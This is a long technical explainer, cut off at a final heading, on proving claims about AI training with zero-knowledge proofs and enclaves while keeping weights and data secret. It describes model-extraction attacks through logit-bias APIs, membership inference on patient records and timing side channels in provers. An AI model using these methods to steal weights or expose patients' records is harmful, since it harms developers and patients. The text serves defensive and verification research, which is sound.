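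The running total reveals even more, because the design makes it public. Its increase from one step to the next depends on the exact dimensions of the model and the amount of text per step. For example, one common type of layer needs about 202.4 million multiplications per token, excluding those that compare tokens with each other, if the layer is 4,096 wide and its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, is 11,008 wide. If the feed-forward part were 11,264 wide, the figure would be 205.5 million, or 1.6% more. A rival who had narrowed the architecture down to a few candidates could test them against the total, even if the developer had salted the hash of the specification. The developer could prove the claim without this disclosure by keeping the total in a commitment and proving in zero knowledge that it is below the limit.

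### Estimated costs

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because the GPUs would have to work in a strictly repeatable order. They list thirteen unsolved problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. They estimate that the proof would involve 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints (elementary equations) per training step. At their estimated speed of about 10⁹ constraints per second on 1,024 GPUs, proving each step that the verifier challenges would take about seven hours.

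These figures are far below an earlier estimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check each other's AI development while protecting models, data and code. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the paper estimates that zero-knowledge proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computation as training, and predicts that the developer could not keep the model's architecture secret. At that overhead, a proof for the example model would take more than 5,000 years on the machines that trained it in about four days.

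Most of the difference comes from checking less. One matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B produces about 33.6 million numbers, and the checking program samples 4,605 of them, or one in 7,300. Each check also takes about 11 times less work with circuits built for the GPU's own number format than with software emulation. Together, these reduce the work by a factor of about 80,000, and skipping the steps that the verifier never challenges reduces it further. Sampling can miss an error that affects only a few numbers, but it doesn't weaken secrecy, because the sampled values stay in the witness.

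The measured overheads of existing systems also suggest that the 500,000 figure is not fixed. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long to prove a step as to carry it out. But that measurement is for fine-tuning a small set of added weights, while a full training step has to update all of the model's weights.

### Has anyone proved backpropagation at this scale?

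Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients, the riskiest of their thirteen problems. They write in one place that nobody has demonstrated this for a model with a million weights or more. Yet Sun and colleagues reported proofs in 2023 that cover backpropagation for a network of 10 million weights. Kaizen did the same for a network of similar size.

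The full version of the problem is narrower because it requires a transformer with at least a million weights and gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. zkDL meets neither condition. Its test network was a plain stack of layers, and it computed with whole numbers, after multiplying every value by 2¹⁶ and rounding. zkDL's results therefore show that the short version of the statement is wrong but are consistent with the full version.

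Bit-for-bit agreement is hard because GPUs round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In a common 16-bit format, adding 8 and −8 and then 0.003 gives about 0.003, but adding 8 and 0.003 and then −8 gives 0. A proof like zkDL's uses whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't have this effect, so it covers a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU normally performs. Over hundreds of thousands of steps, the small differences can add up to different weights. A developer that trained in the usual way and then proved a whole-number version would have a valid proof about a model it never released.

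## How much can a verifier learn from the results it is allowed to see?

Ten thousand test scores reveal almost nothing about a model's weights, but a single score can be evidence that the developer trained on a particular patient's record. Neither an enclave nor a zero-knowledge proof limits this kind of leak, because both hide a computation's inner workings but release its result, and a correct result that depends on the secrets reveals something about them. Allen and colleagues compare an enclave to a black box that conceals everything by default and reveals only selected data, but somebody still has to select that data.

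zkLLMPoT proves a checkpoint's score using texts and a loss function chosen by the auditor. Its privacy guarantee covers the messages of the proof but not what the score itself reveals. Liang and colleagues assume the auditor follows the procedure, but an auditor who does so can still choose texts whose score reveals information about one patient.

### How a loss reveals membership

For a text of n tokens x₁, ..., xₙ, the average loss is

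loss = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + ... + log p(xₙ | x₁, ..., xₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that assigns every token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of about 2.08 nats per token. Training on a text raises the probabilities of its tokens, which lowers the loss on that text.

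Membership inference uses this effect to decide whether a given item was in the training data. The simplest attack classifies a text as a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold, but this confuses texts the model has seen with texts that are easy to predict. A standard consent form, for example, has a low loss under almost any model. Stronger attacks therefore compare the loss with that of a reference model that did not train on the text.

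Researchers judge an attack by its true-positive rate, which is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members it flags. An accusation is weak evidence if the attack often flags non-members, so the usual test is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, where guessing would score 1%. A second measure, the AUC, is the probability that a random member gets a higher membership score than a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5.

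### Evidence from large language models

Membership inference attacks often fail on pretraining data. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that these attacks barely beat guessing on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They attribute this to models training on very large datasets for only a few passes, and to the blurred line between text that is in the training data and text that isn't. For example, a news report may be absent from the training data while a near-copy of it is present.

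Some earlier successes came from flawed tests. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A simple word-count classifier that made no use of the model caught 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate, because the language of the articles had changed between the two periods. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, avoid this problem by taking a checkpoint from the middle of a training run. Texts already used in training are the members, and texts later in the same shuffled queue are the non-members. None of the six published attacks they tried on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

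Attackers with more computing power do better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to test an attack called LiRA. For each text, LiRA compares the target model's loss with the losses of models that trained on the text and models that didn't. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for models of up to a billion weights that saw each text once. For one model, ten passes over the data raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80. Even among the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 287 were not in it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated LiRA's effectiveness, especially for models whose developers took standard steps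 against overfitting.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurement of a single exposure, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with added documents. They paired documents of similar length, source and difficulty, then flipped a coin to choose which one of each pair to add. The official model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the added documents, served as an ideal reference that no real attacker would have.

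One exposure lowered a document's loss by 0.022 nats per token on average, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The effect was small but consistent, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of the 4,832 main pairs. How well an attacker could use it depended on the reference model:

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
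|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 at best | Not reported |
| Public checkpoint from before the last stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| Model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| Ideal reference | 0.77 | 13 |

Even with the ideal reference, the attack caught only 3.8% of members (records used in training) at a 1% false-positive rate, or 8.8% after a statistical refinement. Suppose a verifier tests 100,000 records and the developer trained on 200 of them. At the 3.8% rate, the attack would flag about 8 of the 200 and about 998 of the others, so more than 99% of the flags would be wrong. If half of the tested records were members, 79% of the flags would be right.

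Results vary widely around these averages. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack caught 52% of StackExchange posts, which are short and formulaic, but under 6% of scientific papers. Medical records are often short and formulaic too, but none of these studies tested them. Repetition also has a large effect. Seeing a paper eight times lowered the model's loss on it by 0.16 nats per token, and the attack caught 79% of such papers. Turning the model into a chat assistant afterwards removed only about a tenth of the average effect.

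The results for collections matter more for the example's second claim, that the developer left out a named dataset. Thirteen pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model was trained on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. But each pair needs a comparable document that the developer certainly didn't use. Without one, the verifier can easily reach the wrong conclusion. Scientific papers that neither model was trained on also became more probable, by 0.042 nats per token, which is nearly twice the effect of training on a paper itself. This was apparently because the altered run had included other scientific papers.

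### What an auditor can add

A commercial auditor is unlikely to retrain the developer's model, but it may get a reference from the protocol itself. Liang and colleagues' protocol also lets a developer prove that a checkpoint has improved on an earlier one. An auditor who sees both scores can use the older checkpoint as its reference, which resembles the second row of the table. Scores from the middle of a run are riskier still. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of the stage. An auditor who could test checkpoints saved soon after the medical text went in would therefore have a stronger signal than one who could test only the finished model.

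The auditor can also submit variants of one text. If it knows a patient's name, age and hospital but not the diagnosis, it could request the loss on twenty versions of the record that differ only in the diagnosis, and see which has the lowest loss. Because the versions are otherwise almost equally hard to predict, comparing them removes much of the noise that weakens ordinary attacks. A common disease could get a low loss even if the model had memorised nothing about the patient, so the auditor would have to compare the results with those for an invented patient. This attack is inferred from how the loss works, and no one has reported using it against a training proof. It would succeed only if the model had memorised the record to some degree.

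### How output scores reveal weights

Model extraction is an attempt to recover the weights themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to recover precise weights from commercial language models through ordinary paid access (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They exploited the last layer, which turns a short list of internal numbers into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

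For example, suppose a tiny model has one internal number and a vocabulary of three tokens, with last-layer weights 2, 3 and 5. When the internal number is 1, the logits are (2, 3, 5), and when it is 4, they are (8, 12, 20). Every output is a multiple of (2, 3, 5). An observer who notices this learns that the model has one internal number and that its weights are in the ratio 2:3:5. The observer can't tell whether the weights are 2, 3 and 5 or 4, 6 and 10, because doubling the weights and halving the internal number gives the same logits.

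A model of width h produces each output by combining the same h lists of numbers, using its h internal numbers as weights. An attacker can find h by collecting outputs for more than h prompts and using standard linear algebra to count how many are linearly independent. The same calculation recovers the last layer up to an unknown h × h transformation.

Commercial services didn't return complete logits, but some returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to any token. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time to push them into the top five. If token i then shows a log-probability yᵢ and the usual favourite R shows yᵣ, the difference between their original logits is

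zᵢ − zᵣ = yᵢ − yᵣ − B

Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives each token's logit relative to R. Recovering the whole last layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. Finding the width of a version of GPT-3.5 cost about $200, and OpenAI confirmed the width but asked the researchers not to publish it.

OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several ways to do this, including adding noise, limiting biased queries, and forbidding customers to combine biases with log-probabilities. Without that combination, the attack costs ten times as much. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that many services, including Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models, still show scores for the top 20 tokens.

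Later attacks recover more parameters or need less output. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm for recovering further output-layer parameters by fitting an ellipsoid to log-probabilities. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, use only the identity of the chosen token. Earlier attacks could recover only differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong recover that amount from rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers just above 32 are spaced twice as far apart as numbers just below it, so a carefully chosen bias makes one token or the other win depending on the absolute size of the logits. An attacker who knows the range in which a pair of logits lies can recover both exactly with at most 52 queries. Chen and Gong used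 this method to extract the whole last layer of a small model, a table of 512 by 64 weights, again up to a transformation. A service can stop this leak by subtracting the largest logit from all the logits before it adds the bias.

None of these attacks recovers weights beyond the output layers. If the example model is 4,096 wide and has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, or 1.9% of the total. An auditor could extract that layer through zkLLMPoT by choosing a loss function that counts only the last token of each text, so that every score is one log-probability. But the auditor would need about 131 million scores to extract the layer and about 17 million just to find the model's width. At 41 seconds per proof, the fastest time that Liang and colleagues report for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, 131 million separate proofs would take one GPU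 170 years. An enclave can return a score nearly as fast as the model runs, so a developer who uses one needs to set an explicit limit on the number of scores.

A thief may be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model that was good at mathematics. Copies trained on only the model's top scores for each next token recovered 12% of its private capability, those trained on all its scores recovered 56%, and those trained on text it had written recovered 96%. An auditor that receives only losses doesn't get such text unless it also buys access to the model.

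### A leakage budget

A leakage budget is an agreed limit on how much a verifier may learn over a series of checks. The obvious way to set one is to count the bits in the answers. For the example model's 14 GB of weights, ten thousand answers come to:

| Form of each answer | Bits per answer | Total | Share of 14 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss as a 32-bit number | 32 | 40 kB | 0.0003% |
| Loss between 0 and 16, rounded to 0.1 | About 7.3 | 9.2 kB | 0.00007% |
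| Pass or fail | 1 | 1.25 kB | 0.000009% |

If a verifier receives b bits in total, its chance of guessing a secret correctly can rise by a factor of at most 2ᵇ, whatever questions it asks. Forty kilobytes is 320,000 bits and the weights take up 112 billion, so the verifier is still far from having a copy. The margin is smaller for a developer who fine-tuned a public model and may have only a 4 MB file of added weights to protect, because 40 kB is 1% of that file.

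Counting bits in the same way is nearly useless for protecting training data. Whether a particular patient's record was in a cancer clinic's collection is a yes-or-no question, which takes one bit to answer. A verifier who thought the odds were even could in principle become certain after a single pass-or-fail result. A diagnosis chosen from 70,000 codes takes about 17 bits, which would fit into one 32-bit loss. Real losses are noisy, so the verifier will usually be less than certain, but a budget of 320,000 bits doesn't rule out its becoming certain about thousands of patients. A budget for data has to limit what the verifier can infer about each person, which depends on the questions it asks.

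### Bands and rounded scores

zkLLMPoT already has the auditor name a range of acceptable scores, but the auditor also sees the score. The developer could keep it in a commitment and prove only that it lies in the band. Suppose the band runs from 2.00 to 2.50 nats and the score is 2.31. In hundredths, the developer computes 231 − 200 = 31 and 250 − 231 = 19, and proves that both differences fit into six binary digits, which can hold 0 to 63. It does this by committing to the digits, proving that each digit b satisfies b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and proving that the digits add up to the right number. A score of 2.60 would make the second difference −10. In the wrap-around arithmetic of the proof, that becomes a number of about 255 digits, so the proof would fail.

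The extra equations add very little to the model's own computation. But the verifier no longer learns how close the score was to the edge of the band, and it can't reuse the score for another comparison. It also has to choose a sensible band beforehand, which according to Liang and colleagues requires calibration data for each new task.

A verifier who can repeat the check with new bands can undo the protection by halving the interval each time. Eleven checks are enough to find a loss between 0 and 16 to the nearest hundredth. If the verifier places the edge of the band at the threshold of a membership attack, a single pass or fail gives the result of that attack. Bands therefore work best when the two sides fix them in advance and apply them to an average over many texts.

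Rounding is simpler and leaves the verifier with more information. Rounding to 0.1 nats per token would usually hide the 0.022 that one exposure contributes, but not the 0.16 from eight exposures. It would preserve the differences of about 0.3 that Liang and colleagues expect from specialist fine-tuning. The developer must round the average per token rather than the total, because one exposure changes the total for a 500-token text by 11 nats, which rounding to 0.1 wouldn't hide. Rounding errors cancel over many texts, so a verifier can still detect that the developer used a whole collection.

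### Limits on the questions

A limit of ten thousand scores prevents extraction of the last layer, which needs thirteen thousand times as many. Carlini and colleagues point out that commercial services struggle to enforce such limits because one customer can open many accounts. The limits are easier to enforce on a regulator or treaty partner, though several verifiers could pool their answers. They also make an honest verifier's measurements less precise. If losses vary by about 0.5 nats from text to text, the average over 10,000 texts is accurate to about 0.005 nats, but the average over 100 only to about 0.05.

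One question can be enough to expose a patient, so the developer also needs some control over what the verifier asks. Reporting only the average loss over a set of texts helps, unless the verifier can choose overlapping sets and subtract their totals. If 1,000 texts have a total loss of 2,310.0 and the same texts without one record have a total of 2,307.9, that record's loss is 2.1.

The two sides could have a third party draw the texts at random from an agreed pool after the developer has committed to the weights, so that the developer can't tune the model to them and the verifier can't target a particular person. The verifier then has to trust the third party to keep the selection secret until the commitment, and it can no longer follow up a suspicion, such as a report that the developer used a particular hospital's archive. One compromise would be to let the verifier name a collection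 but not individual texts, and to publish only a pass or fail for the whole collection. That would protect individual patients fairly well, but it would still reveal whether the developer used the hospital's archive, which the developer may or may not be entitled to keep secret.

### Differentially private training

All these limits restrict what the verifier receives. Differentially private training instead restricts how much the model can depend on any one record, so that no question about the model can reveal much about it. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

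Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the two datasets lead to nearly the same models with nearly the same probabilities. δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If S is the set of models for which an attack flags the record, the formula becomes a limit on the attack: its true-positive rate is at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. Applying the formula to the models for which the attack doesn't flag the record gives a second limit, which is tighter when ε is large. Ignoring δ, the limits at a 1% false-positive rate are:

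| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The limit holds no matter how many queries are made, even if the weights leak. It covers even the most unusual patient in the collection, whereas the experiments on OLMo measured how often an attack succeeds on typical documents. But at ε = 8 the limit is so loose that it guarantees almost no privacy, although real attacks may succeed much less often than it allows.

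The usual method changes each training step. The developer computes a separate gradient for every record and shortens any that are longer than a set maximum. With a maximum of 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The developer then sums the gradients and adds enough random noise to mask any one of them. Separate gradients take extra computation, and the noise tends to make the model worse.

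The guarantee weakens for groups of records. If a patient has eight records and the method protects each one with ε = 1, the guarantee for the patient is only ε = 8, and a collection of a thousand records has practically no protection. A verifier can therefore still use scores to test whether the developer used a whole dataset. It can no longer learn much about a single record this way, so to check that the developer excluded one, it would have to rely on a proof about the committed training data.

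Hospitals may want evidence that the developer trained the model this way. Confidential-DPproof, a system Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2024, provides this evidence without revealing the data or the model. According to figures collected by Liang and colleagues, it took about 100 hours for a simple statistical model with 41,000 weights. The verifier had to stay online throughout and got no proof it could pass on, so a second hospital would have to repeat the process. The example model has about 170,000 times as many weights.

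An enclave could prove at a much larger scale that training shortened the gradients and added noise, if the public part of the training program contained those steps. The enclave would also have to keep the random seed for the noise secret, because anyone who obtained it could regenerate the noise and subtract it. The developer therefore could not publish the seed to let others repeat the run.

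## Does a zero-knowledge proof protect the weights from the cloud that computes it?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the verifier but not from the cloud that computes it. The machine that makes the proof normally holds the whole witness, including the weights, unencrypted, and the operator of an ordinary rented machine can read its memory. An enclave hides the weights from the operator, but the developer must trust the chip's maker, and the verifier gets little more than a hash of the program that ran.

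The toy proof about the row (1, 4) shows why the machine needs the secrets. To answer the challenge 4, the machine had to multiply each secret number by 4 and add a random number to each result. The random numbers need as much protection as the row itself. An operator who copied only the first random number, 6, could subtract it from the developer's reply, 10, and divide by 4 to get the first weight, 1.

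*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a service provider runs its own model, makes the proofs and keeps the weights secret from its clients. The proofs don't need to hide the weights from the provider, which already has them. A developer that rents its machines is worse off, because it also wants to keep the weights from the company that computes the proof.

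Spreading the proof over a cluster doesn't by itself protect the weights. The lecture slides *Collaborative zkSNARKs* show ordinary distributed proving as a cluster in which every machine receives the witness, which includes the weights. This makes the proof faster, but the weights can then leak from any of the machines.

A developer who buys proving as a service should also check that the proofs are zero-knowledge. Allen and colleagues point out that people in the blockchain industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short. A short proof that isn't zero-knowledge could leak weights to the verifier too.

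### Proving on the developer's own machines

The simplest remedy is for the developer to generate the proof on its own hardware. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer repeats each challenged step and runs the proving software there, so secrecy depends only on its own building and staff.

The hardware needed for a proof depends on the claim. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving the score of a 13-billion-weight model takes 131 seconds on one A100 GPU, so the developer in the example could buy one GPU and prove scores in its office. Repeating a training step is also feasible. One step of the example run takes 6 x 7e9 x 4e6, or about 1.7e17, operations, and a server with eight H100s could do that in about 21 seconds at Shavit's rate. Proving the step takes much more computation. The estimate of seven hours on 1,024 GPUs is for a model 58 times larger, but even a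 small fraction of that would probably require more GPUs than a developer who rents them owns.

Such a developer could rent cloud computers for part of the work. For many proofs, much of the computing time goes into sums like the one in a Pedersen commitment, in which secret numbers multiply public group elements. The developer can add a random mask to each secret number, let the cloud compute the sum, and subtract the masks' contribution. In the toy group, masks of 6 and 9 turn the row (1, 4) into (7, 2). The cloud computes 2·7 + 3·2 = 20, which wraps around to 9. The masks contribute 2·6 + 3·9 = 39, which wraps around to 6, and 9 − 6 = 3 is the correct sum. But computing the masks' contribution takes as much work as the original sum, so the developer needs a shortcut or has to do it in advance. If the developer reused the masks for the next checkpoint, the cloud could see how each weight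 had changed.

### Splitting the witness among servers

The developer can instead split the witness among several servers so that none of them sees it. *Multi-Party Proof Generation in QAP-based zk-SNARKs* (2021) notes that several earlier schemes for outsourcing proofs required trusted servers, whereas the Trinocchio system split the witness this way.

Suppose two servers compute the same sum for the row (1, 4). The developer sends server A two random numbers, 5 and 9, and sends server B the numbers 7 and 6. 5 + 7 wraps around to 1, and 9 + 6 wraps around to 4. Server A computes 2·5 + 3·9 = 37, which wraps around to 4, and server B computes 2·7 + 3·6 = 32, which wraps around to 10. The two results add up to 14, which wraps around to the correct answer, 3. Each server receives only random numbers, and neither has to contact the other. Multiplying two secret numbers, however, requires messages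 between the servers.

Ozdemir and Boneh (2022), in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, adapted four existing proof systems to work this way and built and measured three of them. Over a 3-gigabit-per-second connection, three servers, at most one of them dishonest, took about as long to produce a proof as a single machine. Splitting the work added little time because these proofs consist largely of operations that servers can carry out on their own shares. Ozdemir and Boneh expected a naive combination to be millions of times slower than the computation it proves, because proving and splitting each slow a computation by a factor of thousands. A stricter protocol, which keeps the witness secret as long as even one server is honest, took about twice as long as a single machine because each server repeats its work on check values that detect tampering. With two servers, that is four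 times the total computing time. Including network traffic, a proof with about a million constraints cost 3 cents, compared with half a cent on one machine.

A million constraints is far fewer than the 2.6 × 10¹³ that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate for one step of a 405-billion-weight model. In the two-server protocol, the servers exchange 128 bytes per constraint, so they would exchange 3.3 petabytes for that step. This would take 103 days at 3 gigabits per second, or about 18 hours at 400 gigabits per second.

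The measurements also leave out a preparatory phase, in which the servers generate random numbers for later multiplications. Ozdemir and Boneh put this at about 5 microseconds per constraint, which is negligible next to the 200 or more that their fastest prover needs. On GPUs, however, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a proving speed equivalent to about 1 microsecond per constraint on each GPU, so the preparation could take longer than the proof unless it became faster too.

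Hash functions are another obstacle, because evaluating them on split data is extremely slow. If a proof system commits to its intermediate values with Merkle trees, each server can commit to its own share to avoid this, but the proof and the verifier's work then grow with the number of servers.

Later systems try to reduce this overhead. *Collaborative SNARKs*, a reading list from TACEO, a company that works on such proofs, describes two. EOS lets the party that outsources the proof speed up the servers' joint work, and explores using the proof itself to detect cheating. zkSaaS packs several secrets into one set of shares, so each server handles fewer numbers, but the system tolerates fewer dishonest servers. *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) aims to distribute the whole computation and keep it secure when servers break the rules.

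All of this depends on the servers not pooling their shares. Running the servers as three virtual machines from one cloud company gives no protection, since the company can read all three. Using three companies in one country may not give much more if a government can order all of them to hand over their shares.

Splitting is also useful when different parties hold the secrets, such as a developer with training data and a hospital with records. For this case, *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024) defines a guarantee that up to t dishonest provers working together learn nothing about the others' secrets except whether the full witness is valid. Even this can reveal a secret. If the developer and the hospital try to prove jointly that a record is absent from the training data and the proof fails, the hospital learns that the developer used the record. Ozdemir and Boneh warn that participants must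 consider the worst that a statement's validity could reveal.

### Proving on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer would encrypt the witness, the cloud would run the proving software on the encrypted values, and the developer would decrypt the result and send the verifier an ordinary proof. This method needs only one cloud company, and the developer has to trust only the encryption.

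Peng and colleagues rate the overhead of homomorphic encryption as very high, compared with high for splitting data among servers and low for enclaves. That overhead would also apply to computing the proof. If encryption made every operation 10,000 times slower, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 131-second proof of a score would take about 15 days.

A dishonest cloud could in principle still learn something from failed proofs. It could tamper with the encrypted values so that the proof fails only if a certain secret bit is 1, then watch whether the developer asks for the proof again.

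### Proving inside an enclave

An enclave can run the proving software as well as the training program, and release nothing but the proof.

Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode didn't affect the GPU's arithmetic, so a proof that runs on one GPU should lose little speed. But they didn't time a proof, and the encrypted connection would slow software that keeps moving data between the processor and the GPU.

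If the enclave fails, the attacker gets the weights but still can't make the verifier accept a false claim, because the proof is mathematically sound and the verifier can check it without relying on the chip. If the developer had sent only an attestation, a stolen signing key could have exposed the weights and also made the evidence worthless.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object to using enclaves for international verification because a handful of companies own the designs, and states can't be expected to trust any one company's supply chain. The objection is weaker for a proof made inside an enclave, because a state can trust the proof without trusting the chip. But the developer still has to trust the chip's maker with its weights.

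Proving may also leak more through side channels than training does, because proving software often takes shortcuts that depend on the numbers it handles.

### Shortcuts that depend on secrets

The best-known case is Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides the amount of each payment and uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the payment is valid. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson (2020), in *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions*, found that the time needed to make the proof depended on the hidden amount.

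Tramèr explained the cause in a talk, *Linking anonymous transactions via remote side-channel attacks*. The software broke the secrets into binary digits, multiplied each digit by a public point on an elliptic curve, and added up the results. The programmers had it skip the zeros, since they add nothing to the sum. The number 7, which is 111 in binary, takes three additions, while 8, which is 1000, takes one. Larger amounts tend to contain more ones, so their proofs tend to take longer.

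Tramèr and colleagues thought this would be hard to measure remotely in Zcash, because an outsider doesn't normally know when someone starts making a proof. Tramèr named outsourced proving as a case where remote measurement might be possible.

The same kind of leak has been found in other software. Zellic's *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation*, part of a security audit of the Penumbra cryptocurrency project, reports that generating a proof took about 341 milliseconds for a non-zero amount and 335 for zero. Penumbra's developers considered the problem outside their threat model.

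An attacker on the same processor can observe much finer detail. Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger (2024), in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, examined the arithmetic used in many proof systems, in which numbers wrap around at a large prime. After adding a public constant to a secret number, some software subtracts the prime only if the sum is too large. To detect the subtraction, the attacker removes its instructions from the processor's cache, a small and fast memory, then waits and loads them again. If they load quickly, the prover used them during the wait.

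With Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, the attack typically revealed one bit of each 31-bit number, and nine bits in cases that favoured the attacker. Reinforced Concrete, a hash function that uses a look-up table, leaked 46 to 50% of its input on average. Adding a salt doesn't prevent the leak, because the attacker observes the secret while the machine hashes it.

For a model's weights, the one bit could be each weight's sign. On a clock of 11 numbers, a weight of −3 becomes 8. Adding a constant of 5 gives 13, so the software has to subtract 11. For a weight of +3, the sum is only 8, so the software subtracts nothing. Real weights, rounded to small whole numbers, would behave the same way, and the signs of 7 billion weights amount to 875 MB. This is inferred from the mechanism, since Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test a model. A prover that packs several weights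 into one number, or hashes values derived from the weights, wouldn't leak the signs so directly.

Their attack has practical limits too. They added filler instructions in some demonstrations to make the two cases easier to tell apart, and they did not attack a complete proof system in use. The fix is to use versions of Poseidon that take the same time for every input, which were only 7 to 16% slower. They also suggest splitting the witness among servers as a possible defence. This should work well against skipped zeros, because each server's share of a zero is a random number, so the server has no zero to skip.

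### What could vary in a training proof

None of these timing studies measured a proof about machine learning, so the possibilities below are inferences from how such proofs work.

Neural networks that use ReLU produce many zeros, and software adds more when it pads short documents to the same length. If the prover skips zeros, its running time reveals roughly how many there are, which leaks information about the activations or the length of the documents.

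Sparse updates could leak information in a similar way. With the simplest training method, each step changes only the input-table entries for tokens in the batch. A prover that handled only the changed entries would take longer for a batch with a wide vocabulary than for a batch of repetitive medical forms. If it reused old commitments for frozen layers, its running time would also reveal how much of the model the developer had frozen.

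Many systems prove functions such as softmax by looking up values in a table and counting how often they use each entry. If the software skips unused entries, the proving time depends on how many different values occurred. An attacker who can watch the cache may also see which part of the table the prover reads, as with the hash function Reinforced Concrete.

In the design with a private specification, the checking program's running time could reveal the size of the architecture. A general program that checks a list of layers one by one will normally run longer for a larger architecture, unless the developer pads the list to a fixed length.

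An operator with access to ordinary memory doesn't need these clues, because it can read the weights directly. The clues matter when the proof runs in an enclave, and a verifier may be able to use them too. A verifier who sends a challenge knows when the work can start and when the answer arrives, unlike an outsider watching Zcash. Timing a 131-second proof to the millisecond gives at most about 17 bits of information, which is far too little to reconstruct the weights but possibly enough to confirm a suspicion about one record.

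The developer can prevent this by sending every answer at a fixed deadline. Adding random delays is weaker because, as Tramèr pointed out for wallet software, an attacker who repeats the measurement can average them out. A deadline doesn't hide the running time from the operator, who can see when the machine finishes computing. To hide it from the operator too, the developer needs proving software that takes the same time for all inputs, which means giving up the speed gained by skipping zeros.

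### The example on rented machines

If the developer in the example trains on ordinary rented machines, the cloud company can copy the weights during training, whichever proving method the developer uses. The options below, except the one in the first row, therefore assume that training runs in enclaves.

| Training | Proving | Who can see the plaintext weights | Secrecy during proving depends on | Cost of protecting the proof |
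|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rented machines | Any method | Cloud company, during training | Already lost | Not applicable |
| Rented enclaves | Ordinary rented machines | Cloud company, during proving | The company's honesty | None |
| Rented enclaves | Developer's own machines | Developer | Its own premises and staff | Buying the hardware |
| Rented enclaves | Servers at separate companies | Developer; also the companies if enough of them collude | Companies not pooling their shares | About 1 to 2 times the proving time, measured on small proofs |
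| Rented enclaves | One cloud, on encrypted data | Developer | The encryption | Very high |
| Rented enclaves | Rented enclaves | Developer; also the cloud company if it breaks the enclave | The chip's maker and leak-free proving software | Probably low; not measured for proofs |

For proving a score, the developer's own hardware is the best choice, since one GPU is enough and no other company handles the weights. For proving claims about training steps, the enclaves are more realistic. The developer already trusts the chip's maker with the weights during training, so proving in the same kind of enclave adds no new company to trust. It does add new software, which the developer should test for timing leaks before giving it the key.

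## How can a rival state check a training run without obtaining the model?

A rival state could check a training run by collecting hashes of the developer's network traffic and having a sample of that traffic recomputed in a sealed room on the developer's premises. So far this is only a proposed design. The same state may also try to steal the model, which calls for a different defence because a thief has to get in from outside, while a treaty lets a verifier bring its own equipment into the building.

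### The rival as thief

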